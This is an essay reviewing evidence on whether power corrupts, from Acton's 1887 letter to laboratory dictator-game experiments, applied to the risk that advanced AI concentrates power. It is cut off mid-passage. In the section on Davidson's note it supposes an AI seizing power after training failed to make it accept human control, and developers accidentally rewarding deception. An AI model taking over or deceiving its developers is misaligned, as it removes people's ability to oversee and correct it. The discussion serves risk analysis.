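# Does unchecked power corrupt its holders? The evidence, and what it implies for control of advanced AI

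## What "power corrupts" claims and how it can be tested

"Power corrupts" is the claim that people who gain control over others behave worse because they have it. The idea is ancient, but its best-known wording comes from an 1887 letter by the English historian Lord Acton. Psychologists, economists and political scientists have since tried to find out how far it is true. Few of them doubt that powerful people often behave badly, but researchers disagree about why. Bad people may be better at gaining power. Alternatively, power may make decent people worse, free people to do what they always wanted, or put them in situations where almost anyone would do harm.

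For AI, the claim that power corrupts bears on one scenario in particular, in which a well-meaning company, government or person gains a decisive advantage (a lead in AI large enough to overcome all rivals and opposition) and keeps it for decades. *Extreme power concentration* (Rose Hadshar, 2025), a profile for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a fictional version in which a firm called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. By 2035 its executives and those of another firm steer every major decision through AI systems they control, and have no need to seize power openly. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power" and may lack the maturity to wield it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, counts dangerous concentration of power among the two biggest risks, according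 to *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026). *Paths to extreme power concentration*, by the pseudonymous forecaster nonplus (2026), estimates a roughly 23% chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. That figure rests partly on gut estimates, and it assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers intend. Most of the risk in the forecast involves a head of government.

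### Acton's letter

Acton was writing about the ethics of history. Mandell Creighton, a clergyman and later a bishop, edited the *English Historical Review* and had published two more volumes of his history of the papacy. Acton, a Catholic, reviewed them for Creighton's journal, and in his covering letter he called the review "the work of an enemy", according to *Acton on Moral Judgements in History*. Creighton printed it but privately objected to the charge that he had whitewashed the popes, as First Things' *Power and corruption* recounts. Acton's reply of 5 April 1887 contains the famous sentence.

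In the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*, Acton and Creighton argue about how historians should judge people in authority. Creighton wanted to make some allowance for them, but Acton would not judge "Pope and King" more gently than other men. He wrote that any presumption should be against holders of power and should increase with their power, because "Historic responsibility has to make up for the want of legal responsibility." Acton had heard that Elizabeth I asked a gaoler to murder Mary, Queen of Scots. No court would try her for this, so historians had to judge her. The maxim follows: "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely."

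People who quote Acton often drop "tends to", which matters because one good king does not refute a tendency. The second half, "absolute power corrupts absolutely", has no such hedge, and Acton offered no separate argument for it. Several of his examples held power that was far from absolute, including Elizabeth and William III, who both had to deal with parliaments.

Acton also did not settle on a cause. He wrote that "Great men are almost always bad men", even when they have influence and no authority, which suggests that the badness comes before the office. He then added "corruption by authority", and his point about missing courts suggests a third cause, impunity. Creighton's reply, four days later, emphasizes the position itself. He described the rulers he studied as "men like myself, sorely tempted by the possession of power" and "trammeled" by having to represent an institution. He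 had taken Sixtus IV's approval of the Spanish Inquisition for official routine, but now conceded that Acton was right and that the pope "knew better".

### Four explanations

Modern research has made the same guesses more precise:

- Selection effect: people inclined to behave badly in power are likelier to reach it.
- Change effect: holding power alters a person's motives, beliefs or sympathies.
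- Release effect: power removes restraints, so motives that were already there show in behaviour.
- Situation effect: the position, with its threats and incentives, pushes whoever holds it towards abuse.

If selection fully explains why powerful people abuse power, future abusers already differ from their neighbours before they take office. A ruler picked by lottery would then behave no worse than the average person, and choosing power holders carefully would solve the problem. In *Does power corrupt?*, the AI-risk researcher Ajeya Cotra argues that a good person should avoid power if it corrupts, but should seek it if corrupt people are just more likely to gain it, to make up for them. Cotra suspects that selection is the more robust pattern, and cites Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX, as someone who changed very little after gaining billions of dollars.

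A reader's comment on Cotra's post complicates that advice by pointing out that people do not know their own characters perfectly. Someone may see only a 10% chance that he would turn out "evil" in power. But if evil people are much more likely to win power, the chance that he is evil, given that he wins it, rises to perhaps 30 to 50%. Those figures require evil people to be roughly four to nine times as likely to succeed. So selection alone can be a reason for a well-meaning person not to seek power.

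The change effect predicts that the same person will behave differently late in their time in power than early on, and that the difference should last after they leave office. *Why Does Power Corrupt?* summarises a 2008 post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed an evolutionary cause. He suggested that ancestors who sincerely promised to rule for everyone, then came to enjoy power and exploited it, would have left more descendants than those who openly schemed and whom nobody trusted. Yudkowsky thinks people can overcome this tendency. But if he is right about its origin, a candidate's sincerity is poor evidence of how he will behave later, and vetting for honest intentions would pass the people who mean well at first and later exploit their power.

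Under the release effect, people's conduct changes as soon as nobody can punish it, in ways that differ from person to person, and changes back once the restraint returns. The Star Tribune quotes the biographer Robert Caro's version, "Power always reveals", alongside an experiment on chores. Selfish participants did their share of long, dull tasks when they lacked power but dumped them on a colleague when they had it, while generous participants with power kept the dull tasks for themselves. Nautilus' *Why Power Brings Out Your True Self* describes a similar study, in which feeling powerful led people who keep score in relationships to hand more work to a partner and led helpful people to take on more. The stakes in these studies were small, and feeling powerful is not the same as ruling anyone, but a force that corrupted everyone in the same way would not produce that split.

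If a ruler's situation causes his bad conduct, it hardly matters who the ruler is. A dictator who expects to die if he loses office has a reason to jail his rivals whether he is kind or cruel, and his replacement will have the same reason. The remedy is to change the position itself. Conduct should also improve if the threats disappear, which is compatible with the claim in *Extreme concentration of power over ASI* (ASI is artificial superintelligence) that absolute and secure power would bring out the good in most people.

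The four can also reinforce one another. Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, compares a single project that reaches advanced AI first to the ring in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which corrupts even well-meant attempts to use it, though he does not think the technology has a will of its own. His central mechanism is insulation from social pressure. Most people have both decent and less decent desires. Society rewards the decent ones, and because people are bad at hiding what they want, becoming decent is often easier than faking it. Great power shields its holder from those rewards and punishments, and others stop bringing him bad news. If he did slightly unethical things on the way up, he has already practised excusing them. Worse desires can then grow, in an organisation as well as in a person. Cotton-Barratt concedes that someone with absolute power would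 at least no longer need to do wrong to gain more, and he thinks several competing projects could restore some of the social pressure.

His post is deliberately one-sided, and it describes how corruption might work without offering data. But it identifies a possibility that the list of explanations obscures, which is that losing a restraint can first release a person's existing motives and then change them, because the restraint had kept them stable. An experimenter could test for this change by restoring the restraint and seeing whether conduct stays bad, which would show that the motives had changed, or recovers at once, which would show that they had not. If someone held a decisive advantage in AI, nobody would be in a position to restore the restraint.

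Cotton-Barratt also has an objection that would hold even if power improved people. A project able to take over the world leaves everyone else at its mercy, and he considers that bad in the way that slavery under a kind master is bad.

### What counts as corruption

In everyday use, a corrupt official is one who takes bribes or steals. Experiments often measure something close to this, such as how much money a participant keeps when nobody can object. For the AI case, the definition has to be wider. Self-enrichment may be the least of the worries, since someone who controls most of the world's productive capacity has little need to steal. The definition should also include cruelty and self-serving moral reasoning, in which a person still talks about principles but changes what they mean to suit themselves. *Does power corrupt the mind?*, by Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues, begins with Andy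 Fastow, finance chief of Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal, who said afterwards, "I thought I was doing a good thing."

Refusing to give power back belongs there too, though it can seem prudent to the person who holds the power. Cotton-Barratt observes that keeping control keeps options open, so there is always an argument for handing it over later. One of Cotra's readers describes the same habit in politicians who stay silent to save their influence for a more important moment, which never comes for most of them.

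The hardest case is sincere error that nobody can challenge. 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians as permanent policy. A Roman with the power to do that might take no bribes and love his subjects but still keep slavery for ever. In his letter to Acton, Creighton called a "clear and definite ideal of society" dangerous to its possessors and gave the Inquisition as the result. It is fair to object that calling this corruption stretches the word, since the ruler held the mistaken belief before he had any power. But because of his power, the belief goes uncorrected and everyone has to live under it. His subjects may see little difference from ordinary corruption, so it makes sense to count such error as corruption while keeping it separate from a decline in character.

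### A worked example

A hypothetical example shows how the explanations could each account for part of the abuse. Suppose a test of character, given while people still have to answer to others, finds that 10% of adults and 20% of people who reach high office would abuse power. Ten years later, 35% of those office-holders have abused their power.

The first 10 percentage points are the base rate, which would appear even if officeholders were chosen by lottery. Selection explains the next 10, which requires each would-be abuser to be 2.25 times as likely as anyone else to reach office. Change, release and situation together account for the last 15, but the three percentages don't show how much each cause contributes.

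Suppose a perfect screening procedure keeps out all 20 would-be abusers in every hundred. The other 80 supplied the 15 later cases, a rate of about 19%. If that rate holds, a fully screened hundred will still include about 19 abusers after ten years. Perfect screening therefore nearly halves the number of abusers but cannot reduce it further.

The example works only if the 35% describes the same people who started. Suppose instead that nobody's conduct changed, but 43 of the 80 decent office-holders resigned in disgust or lost to more ruthless colleagues. The original 20 abusers would then be among only 57 remaining office-holders, which is again 35%. A researcher who compared newcomers with ten-year veterans would see what looked like corruption by office, even though selection caused the whole difference.

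### What a good test needs

Random assignment is the standard way to rule out selection. If chance decides who gets power, the powerful and the powerless start out alike on average, and any later difference between them comes from the power. But the participants must also be typical of people in general. In the Stanford Prison Experiment of 1971, students played guards and prisoners in a mock prison, the guards became abusive, and many psychologists took this as evidence for the situation effect. Thomas Carnahan and Sam McFarland later studied the kind of person who volunteers for a prison study. *The Psychology of Political Power* (2022), on the Blog of the APA, reports that they found such volunteers scored higher on aggressiveness, authoritarianism, Machiavellianism, narcissism and social dominance, and lower on empathy and altruism. Randomly assigning these volunteers to roles would make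 the guards and prisoners alike on average, but both groups would still be unusual. The blog also concludes that power does not corrupt and only exposes what is already there. That conclusion is too strong, because a finding about who volunteers cannot show what power does to them afterwards.

A good test also measures the same person before and after they gain power, which guards against the mistake with the ten-year veterans. Measuring again once the power has gone would help to show whether power changed the person or released traits they already had. To find out what accountability does, the test also compares holders who must answer to someone able to penalize bad conduct with holders who don't. Outside the laboratory this comparison can easily mislead, because rulers who intend abuse have good reason to dismantle the courts first, so a missing check may be a result of bad rule rather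 than its cause.

No study does all of this for absolute power, and none is likely to. Laboratory experimenters can assign power at random, but that power covers small sums or dull chores, lasts about an hour, and ends when the experimenter says so. Real offices carry more power, but people reach them through ambition and luck. Hereditary monarchy comes closer to random assignment, because rulers inherit their position by birth, but every king needed soldiers and tax collectors who might refuse him. Hadshar says in an interview with 80,000 Hours that anyone who wants to launch a coup, invade a country or run Amazon needs a great many willing people, which limits how far the project can go. She expects AI to remove that limit, but all the existing evidence comes from people who were still subject to it.

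Applying that evidence to unchecked power means extrapolating beyond the data, and each explanation leads to a different prediction. Acton expected corruption to keep increasing with power. If release accounts for most of the effect, corruption should increase until the last effective check is gone and then level off. A change effect could keep adding to corruption for as long as the holder stays in power, while a situation effect that works through fear might shrink once the holder has nobody left to fear.

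## Who reaches positions of great power

A selection effect can arise because some people want power more than others do, some are better at winning it, and some are better at keeping it. Different traits may matter at each stage, so a bully might badly want office but be unable to win an election.

### Who wants power

*Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service* (Hanna and Wang, 2014) tested whether students who cheat are more likely to want government jobs, using 669 final-year students at seven universities in Bangalore, India. Each student rolled a die 42 times in private and reported the numbers, earning more money for higher ones. Nobody could prove that a particular student had lied, but 34% reported totals that an honest person would reach less than 1% of the time. Students who cheated were 6.3% more likely to want a government job, and students who were more generous in another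 task were less likely to want one.

To test whether the dice game tracks corruption on the job, Hanna and Wang also gave it to 165 government nurses whose attendance an earlier project had checked at random over two years. Nurses who reported above-median totals were 7.1% more likely to be fraudulently absent from work.

In Denmark the pattern ran the other way. Barfort, Harmon and colleagues (2018), in *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service*, tested 862 students of law, economics and political science in Copenhagen. The students silently guessed a die roll, saw the result on a screen and then reported what they had guessed, 40 times in all. An honest student guesses right one time in six. If a student reports Y correct guesses, the estimated share of rounds in which he or she cheated is

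cheat rate = 6/5 × (Y/40 − 1/6)

so 20 correct guesses imply cheating in about 40% of rounds. Students who ranked public administration among their top two career choices cheated 36% of the time, and the others 46%.

Corrupt states do not always attract dishonest people to public jobs, so differences in who wants those jobs may not explain why some states stay corrupt and others stay clean. In 2018 the watchdog Transparency International ranked Russia 138th of 180 countries for corruption, far worse than India at 78th. Yet when Gans-Morse, Kalgin and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Selection into Public Service When Corruption is Widespread*, tested 804 students in Moscow, those who wanted public jobs cheated and bribed less than their classmates and gave more to charity. Among 376 students at a regional university, aspiring civil servants bribed less but cheated more. Students who wanted to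 join the federal civil service, which has better pay and more prestige than other public work, also resembled those heading for business in some ways. In Ukraine, however, Gans-Morse (2022), in *Self-Selection into Corrupt Judiciaries*, found that law students who hoped to become judges, prosecutors or investigators were readier to cheat or bribe than those who wanted to be defence or commercial lawyers.

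Money may explain these differences better than the overall level of corruption. New Danish graduates earned about 5,000 kroner (roughly $830) a month less in public jobs than in private ones. Barfort and colleagues asked students which they would choose at various pay gaps. The higher the public pay, the less honest, on average, were the students who chose public jobs. Once public jobs paid at least 10,000 kroner more than private ones, the students who chose them were less honest than those who chose private jobs. Russian officials also tend to earn less than private employees, while officials in most developing countries earn more. A Ukrainian judge may expect bribes on top of a salary. So dishonest people may go where they expect to make the most money, legally or not. That is a guess from a handful of countries, and the students were choosing between ordinary careers. But great power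 usually brings great wealth, so the Danish evidence suggests it would attract less honest people.

Some people want power for other reasons. Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (2019) ran experimental games with applicants to the German police. The applicants were more trustworthy than non-applicants, returning more of the money a partner had entrusted to them. They also spent more to punish and reward other people's behaviour. Most people would want both traits in a police officer, but an eagerness to enforce norms is more worrying in a ruler who answers to nobody, because he also decides what the norms are.

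### Who wins it

Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020), in *People with disagreeable personalities*, measured the personalities of American undergraduates and business students, then asked about 14 years later how much power they had at work. By "disagreeable" they meant quarrelsome, cold, callous and selfish. The first study covered 457 people and the second covered 214, whose co-workers also rated them. In both, a person one standard deviation more extraverted than average ended up about a quarter of a standard deviation higher in power. The corresponding figures for disagreeableness were 0.045 and 0.020, neither distinguishable from zero. Disagreeable people had no advantage even in organisations with a combative culture.

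The co-workers' ratings suggest that disagreeable people gained no more power than others because two effects cancelled out. Disagreeable people intimidated others more, which was associated with having more power, but they were also less generous and helpful, which was associated with having less. The result is only partly reassuring, because employers who screened well would promote fewer selfish people, and these employers promoted them at the same rate as everyone else.

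The participants were about 38 years old at follow-up, and most were probably far from running a large organisation. That matters because a weak tendency can have a large effect at the extremes. The margin of error in the first study allows a true figure for disagreeableness as high as 0.14, which would hardly be noticeable in an ordinary office. If that relationship held at every level of power, and both power and disagreeableness followed a bell curve, about 8% of people in one-in-a-million positions would come from the most disagreeable 2% of the population, four times their share. With the study's central estimate of 0.045, the share would be about 3%. The research rules out a big advantage for disagreeable people in ordinary careers, but very disagreeable people could still be several times as common at the very top as in the general population.

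Evidence on psychopathic traits, such as callousness and lack of guilt, also points to a small effect. The psychologists Landay, Harms and Credé re-analysed 92 datasets in *Shall we serve the dark lords?* (2019). Medical News Today reported that they found people with psychopathic tendencies slightly more likely to emerge as leaders and slightly less likely to be effective ones. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers said the average chief executive is unlikely to be a psychopath. They also concluded that organisations fail to screen out men with these tendencies, while women are penalised for acting in stereotypically male ways.

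Anderson told Medical Xpress (2020) that his findings do not directly cover elections, though he suspected that disagreeable politicians would struggle to keep the alliances they need. The best data on elected politicians come from Sweden, where the military tested the IQ and leadership potential of nearly every man. In *Who Becomes a Politician?*, Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues (2017) linked such records to everyone who had served as a municipal politician or national legislator. They found that politicians were on average smarter and better leaders than the people they represented, even when compared with others from similar families, and that they came from all social classes in fairly even proportions. Economic models had predicted instead that less able people would go into politics, because they give up less by leaving other work.

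So an open contest can pick capable people without restricting power to an elite. But the Swedish tests measured competence, which doesn't protect against abuse and can enable a ruler with bad intentions to do more harm.

### Who keeps it

Anderson and colleagues leave open whether disagreeable people are better at holding on to power once they have it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples totalling 43,907 people and found that Machiavellianism (manipulating others for one's own ends) and psychopathy were both associated with worse job performance. In ordinary jobs, where a superior judges the work, poor performance should cost people their posts. But a dictator has no superior, and ruthlessness towards rivals may help him keep power more than competence does.

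The honesty of people who apply may also be a poor guide to the honesty of those who stay. *Public sector honesty and corruption* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Tepe and Yair, 2022) used a field experiment in 40 countries in which researchers handed supposedly lost wallets to reception staff and recorded whether they contacted the owner. Public and private employees did so at similar rates, and the honesty of public employees depended on their country's culture. Reception staff don't hold great power, but the result is a reason not to infer officials' character directly from students' career plans.

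### Althaus and Baumann on malevolent leaders

Averages may miss the people who matter most. *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors* (Althaus and Baumann, 2020) focuses on the small minority with very high levels of Machiavellianism, narcissism, psychopathy or sadism. Such people often reach power, as several twentieth-century dictators did. Althaus and Baumann suggest that they might be overrepresented among business, military and political leaders, both because they crave power and because some of their traits help them get it. They also think a leader's character affects how much harm results, since rulers with similar ideologies and institutions have done very different amounts of it. Advanced AI, they argue, could make the harm permanent, because nobody would be able to restrain a malevolent ruler who had obedient AI and perhaps technology that kept him alive indefinitely.

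Althaus and Baumann raise several objections to their own argument. Historians may notice cruelty more readily in leaders who did great harm, which would exaggerate the link between character and atrocity. Extremist ideologies have probably mattered more than personality. Rulers may also become malevolent because they have power. In reply, Althaus and Baumann point out that people with dark traits are drawn to violent ideologies, and that such traits are fairly stable over a lifetime and partly genetic. This answers the objection about ideology better than the objection that power changes rulers. Traits that stay stable in ordinary lives might still shift after ten years of absolute rule, and studies of ordinary people cannot rule that out.

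If the argument is right, screening candidates for power would be valuable, but the most dangerous ones are also the hardest to spot. Much of the research on psychopaths uses prisoners, and a malevolent person with good self-control may never go to prison or see a therapist. Althaus and Baumann therefore want tests that people cannot fake. In Hanna and Wang's study, the dice game predicted which nurses would skip work, while direct questions about attitudes to bribery did not. But the game works because players have no reason to fake honesty, and a candidate for president who knew what it measured would report every roll truthfully.

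### What an AI race selects for

The evidence so far suggests that who gains power depends on the rules people compete under. At work, people have some advantage if their colleagues like them, and Danish pay scales lead greedy people to choose other jobs. Althaus and Baumann note that where there is no rule of law, people who are reluctant to betray and murder are at a considerable disadvantage. This report has no comparable evidence on the people who lead AI projects, but we can make some guesses from the rules of an AI race.

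Some of those rules are reassuring. The head of an AI company needs investors and researchers, and researchers who dislike the boss can leave for a rival. Selfish leaders should therefore be at the same disadvantage as in other firms, at least until AI systems can replace the researchers.

Other rules are less so. In a close race, a leader who delays a system for more safety tests may lose to one who does not. Althaus and Baumann expect malevolent people to take more risks and ignore warning signs when developing AI, which makes an accident more likely but could also help them win. The potential rewards are enormous, and Danish public jobs began to attract cheats when the rewards were large. People who think nobody should have so much power may also refuse to compete. That leaves people who want power and people who believe they can be trusted with it more than their rivals can. The second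 group may be sincere, but a contest full of them favours those most confident in their own judgement, and that confidence is dangerous in someone nobody can correct.

These rules would matter less if a head of government took control of the technology late in the race, which is the scenario behind most of the risk in nonplus's forecast. That leader would have won an election or a struggle within a ruling party, perhaps before AI was an important issue. The character of the person with the decisive advantage would then depend on how that country chooses its leaders.

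### Davidson on people who seize control

Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, argues that leaders of AI projects who decide to use them to take over the world are likely to be less moral than average. Humans vary enormously in how kind they are, and Davidson expects someone willing to seize power for a small group to be self-obsessed and high in dark traits.

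How much a decision to seize control reveals about a leader's character depends on how many decent people would make it too. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of AI leaders have strongly dark traits and that half of those would seize control if they could. If only 2% of the other leaders would do so, 57% of the people who seize control have dark traits. If 20% of the others would, perhaps because they fear that a worse rival is about to do it first, the figure falls to 12%. A race that creates this fear therefore makes seizing control weaker evidence of bad character, but also more common.

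Davidson then compares human and AI takeovers. He expects the average AI to behave better than the average human, because evolution and everyday life often reward people for selfishness, whereas developers reward AI systems for seeming kind and can monitor them closely. An AI that seized power would be worse than the average AI, because its training must have failed. But the training might have failed mainly to make it accept human control, and its other values could still be fairly good. He also thinks humans are more prone to sadism, revenge and disastrous mistakes. Overall, he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

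The comparison treats the two cases unevenly. Davidson says that whether an AI takes over depends more on its respect for rules than on how good its goals are. The same could be true of people. Someone with generous aims but little respect for rules might seize power to end poverty, so a human takeover need not come from sadism or greed. The favorable view of AI also rests on how systems behaved in early 2025. Davidson concedes that future systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward getting things done, which could leave them with drives of little value to humans, and that developers might accidentally reward deception.

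Like Cotton-Barratt, Davidson concedes that even someone with dark traits would have less to gain from treating others badly once securely in power. But someone who enjoys cruelty for its own sake would still have a reason to be cruel.

### A lead that nobody sought

Davidson's argument is about people who choose to seize control. It applies much less to someone who gains a decisive advantage without wanting to rule, such as a chief executive whose researchers make an unexpected breakthrough. Because she has not yet chosen to seize control, her chance of having strongly dark traits in the illustration above is still 5%, the same as for any other AI leader.

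She now has to decide whether to share the lead, give it up or keep it. Keeping it is weaker evidence of bad character than seizing it, because she only has to do nothing, and many decent people would put off such a decision. Over time, though, selection starts again. Leaders who share their advantage no longer have a decisive one, so anyone who still has it ten years later chose to keep it. The advantage can also pass to a less careful rival who overtakes her when she slows down for safety.

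Other people will also want her position. Her deputies, her board and her government would all know that whoever controls the AI could control everything else. If her systems can overpower the courts, no court can enforce rules on the struggle for her position. According to Althaus and Baumann, scruples put people at a disadvantage in lawless conditions, and these conditions are close to that. Even if she is decent and never wanted to rule, she could lose her place to someone who does.

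## What happens when people are given power in experiments

People rarely gain power in politics without seeking it, but laboratory experimenters choose at random which participants get power.

### Early findings

In 1972 the American psychologist David Kipnis asked 28 business students to supervise workers on a simulated task. Half of the students could raise or cut workers' pay or transfer them, while the rest could only try to persuade them. *Replication of Kipnis' "Does Power Corrupt?"* (MacLellan, 2013) reports that the supervisors with these powers made 198 attempts to influence workers and relied on persuasion in only 32. Supervisors without the powers relied on persuasion every time, but they had no other option, so comparing the two groups shows very little.

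Kipnis also asked the student supervisors what they thought of their workers. Those with powers gave lower ratings, and the more often they had tried to influence a worker, the lower the rating. They tended to attribute the workers' effort to pay and other outside pressure, whereas supervisors without powers were almost three times as likely to credit the workers' own motivation. Of the supervisors with powers, 35% wanted to meet a worker for a coffee or a Coke, compared with 79% of the others. A supervisor who gets results by adjusting people's pay can easily conclude that he produced the results himself, and think less of the people who did the work. That would be a change effect, since the power altered his beliefs about other people.

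Each group had only 14 students, however, so the coffee percentages represent about five people and eleven. Forty years later, MacLellan, then an undergraduate, found no published replication and ran a small one himself. His participants hardly used their powers, and he saw no clear difference in how they rated workers, but he had only 28 attempts at influence to analyse.

Later experimenters found that people given power misbehaved in smaller ways. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* describes a study by the psychologist Dacher Keltner and colleagues. They put volunteers in groups of three, chose one at random to rate the other two on a boring task, and then brought in a plate of five cookies. The raters were far more likely to take the last cookie. A hidden camera showed them chewing with their mouths open and scattering crumbs.

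### The approach-inhibition theory

*Power, Approach, and Inhibition* (Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson, 2003) offered a general explanation for results like these. Powerful people have access to more rewards, and fewer people can stop them. According to the theory, this makes them feel good, notice opportunities, think quickly and automatically, and act with less restraint. People with little power face more threats and punishments, so they feel worse, watch for danger, think more carefully and hold back. Psychologists call the first pattern approach and the second inhibition.

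The theory has done well in its largest test. *The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025), a meta-analysis by Tyler Sabey of Arizona State University and colleagues, pooled 1,712 results from 813 independent samples, with 269,534 participants. Power went with more approach and less inhibition, as Keltner's group had predicted. The links with approach were stronger, so power seems to draw people towards rewards more than it dulls their sense of danger.

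Sabey and colleagues also looked at how power affects behaviour. It seems to work through attention, thought and emotion, with emotion accounting for most of the effect. Powerful people feel more pride and happiness and less fear, and these feelings predict their behaviour better than changes in their thinking do. This may make the effect hard to resist, because people can find errors in an argument more easily than they can tell how a good mood is affecting them.

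In Arizona State University's *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), Sabey compares power to caffeine because it strengthens the tendencies people already have. People with power are more likely to help others and speak up, but also to be aggressive, take risky decisions and sexually harass people. An average can hide these opposing effects, which may be why Zhu, He and Sun found no significant overall effect of feeling powerful on helpfulness in *The effects of state power on prosocial behavior* (2024).

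All this looks like a release effect, which suggests that a kind person would stay kind in power. But a kind person who takes more risks and pays less attention to danger can still do great harm by mistake. The meta-analysis is large, but its size can't rule out another explanation for survey findings. Powerful people may be cheerful and bold because employers promote cheerful and bold people.

Other research suggests that power does more than amplify existing traits. The University of Melbourne's *Power corrupts because it inflates narcissism* reports that giving people power increased one component of narcissism, the tendency to exploit others and feel entitled to special treatment. Nicole Mead, who led the research, said that the harm arises when power goes to the people who want it most. If she is right, the people who try hardest to get power are also the ones it makes worse, so the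 effects of selection and change compound each other.

High office may also have opposing effects on its holder. Aleksandra Cichocka and Aleksandra Cislak studied employees in Poland and the United States, and distinguished power over other people from control over one's own life. According to the University of Kent's *Power corrupts but can also ennoble the same person* (2018), power over others was associated with aggression and exploitation, and personal control with the opposite. A senior job usually brings some of both, and a decisive advantage in AI would bring a great deal of both. The Kent account gives no way to tell which would have the stronger effect.

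### A game with real money

Most of these studies measured feelings, opinions or manners. In *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone*, Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues (2015) instead gave students control over other students' earnings. They used versions of the dictator game, in which one participant decides how to share money and the others have to accept the decision.

They started from a simple model of a leader who chooses how far to shift the payouts in his own favour. His utility, meaning how much he benefits overall, is

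U(x) = L + g·x − c(p) × max(x − n, 0)

Here L is the money the leader starts with, x is the size of the shift, and g is what he earns per unit. The norm, n, is the largest shift that other people would accept from a leader. He doesn't feel bad about shifts up to n, but each unit beyond it makes him feel bad by an amount c(p), which depends on his power p. He will therefore break the norm only if g is greater than c(p). Bendahan and colleagues assumed that c(p) falls as power grows.

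Suppose each unit the leader takes earns him 5 points. If each unit beyond the norm also feels as bad as losing 7 points, taking it leaves him 2 points worse off, so he stops at the norm. If more power reduces that discomfort to 4 points, he gains 1 point on every further unit and takes as much as he can. He values money exactly as before but minds breaking the norm less. The followers' losses affect his utility only through the norm.

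In the experiments, followers lost 6 points for every 5 that a leader gained by an antisocial choice, so the group as a whole became poorer.

The first experiment involved 478 students at a Swiss business school. Of these, 162 were randomly assigned to be leaders, and each leader made a single anonymous choice that affected students in the same room. Leaders had either one or three followers and could choose between either three or four ways of sharing the money. Payouts were in points, with 100 points worth $5.60.

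| Leader's choice | Leader gets | A single follower gets | Each of three followers gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 220 | 190 | 190 |
| Prosocial | 210 | 210 | 210 |
| Antisocial | 270 | 130 | 170 |
| Very antisocial (only with four options) | 370 | 10 | 130 |

In the statistical model that Bendahan and colleagues fitted to the results, leaders with the least power, who had one follower and three options, had a 0.39 probability of making an antisocial choice. The probability was 0.61 for leaders with three followers and three options, and 0.59 for leaders with one follower and four options. Leaders with three followers and four options had a 0.78 probability of making an antisocial or very antisocial choice.

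The fourth option widens a leader's discretion, but it also triples the most he can gain over the default, from $2.80 to $8.40, and may make the ordinary antisocial choice look moderate by comparison. So part of what counts as power in the experiment is a larger temptation. Real power usually brings larger temptations too, but discretion and temptation are different causes, and capping a leader's rewards would help only with temptation.

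### What happened as leaders gained power

The second experiment added several rounds of play and a norm for leaders. Before anyone knew who would lead, 270 students said which option a responsible leader should choose. About 81% picked the default, 16% the prosocial option and 3% the antisocial one, and the experimenters told everyone the result. Leaders who then behaved selfishly knew what others expected of them, and most were going against their own stated opinion.

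The game lasted 15 rounds, in three stages of five. All 168 leaders whose results Bendahan and colleagues analysed began with one follower. In the second stage, 72 of them, chosen at random, received two more followers. In the third stage, the same 72 also received a very antisocial option. Nothing changed for the other 96. The table gives the model's estimates of how many leaders behaved antisocially in every round of a stage, and how many never did.

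| Leaders | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growing power: antisocial every time | 20% | 25% | 39% |
| Growing power: never antisocial | 40% | 34% | 22% |
| Constant power: antisocial every time | 14% | 13% | 15% |
| Constant power: never antisocial | 50% | 51% | 49% |

The leaders whose power stayed the same behaved about as well at the end as at the beginning, so repeated opportunities to take money did not corrupt them, at least within one session. Those who gained power got worse, but most of the change came in the third stage, when the very antisocial option appeared. The smaller change in the second stage, when they only gained followers, could be chance. If extra followers made no difference, a change at least that large would still turn up about 6% of the time.

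Nearly all the leaders said beforehand that a responsible leader would not choose the antisocial option, but many later chose it. Among those who had said this, 47% of the leaders with constant power avoided the option throughout the last two stages, compared with 19% of the leaders whose power grew. The second group had behaved slightly worse even before gaining any power, so the growth in power does not explain the whole gap.

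Bendahan and colleagues had given the students a personality test several weeks earlier. Leaders who scored high on honesty made fewer antisocial choices at the start, but the researchers found no sign that honesty slowed the rise in such choices as leaders gained power. Honest leaders kept some of their initial advantage, as the correlation between honesty and antisocial choices was −0.30 in the first stage and −0.22 in the third. Choosing honest leaders would therefore improve conduct at every level of power in this game, but it would not stop conduct from getting worse as power increased. Studies of moral identity, or how central being moral is to someone's self-image, have found more protection against the effects of power.

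Testosterone also seemed to matter. The estimated effect of power on the growth in antisocial choices was more than twice as large for leaders with high testosterone as for those with low testosterone. Men had, on average, over five times as much testosterone as women. The analysis adjusted for sex, but 168 leaders are too few to establish how much the hormone itself contributed.

It is unclear whether power changed the leaders or let them do what they were already willing to do. Some may always have been willing to break the norm for $3 a round but not for $1, the antisocial premium before the fourth option appeared. Taking the extra power away again would have helped to distinguish these explanations, but Bendahan and colleagues did not do so.

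### More followers, or less harm to each

The effect of extra followers may also arise because each follower loses less. An antisocial leader takes 60 points from a single follower, or 20 from each of three. A leader who cares about the total damage has no reason to act differently in the two cases, but one who thinks about the harm to each person may find the choice easier to excuse when there are three followers.

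Bendahan and colleagues concede this but point out that it also happens outside the laboratory, since a politician who steals public money takes very little from each taxpayer. They also had a good reason for the design. If each of three followers had lost 60 points, the leader's gain would have had to rise from 50 to 150 to keep the same ratio of gain to total loss, and nobody could have separated the effect of more followers from the effect of more money.

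Spreading the harm across more followers cannot explain everything in the first experiment, because leaders with one follower and four options also behaved worse, even though that follower bore the entire loss. But it could explain the whole effect of having more followers. That effect was also fragile when Giurge and colleagues repeated the one-choice game at another European university, paying in euros. The second column below gives simple percentages calculated from their counts.

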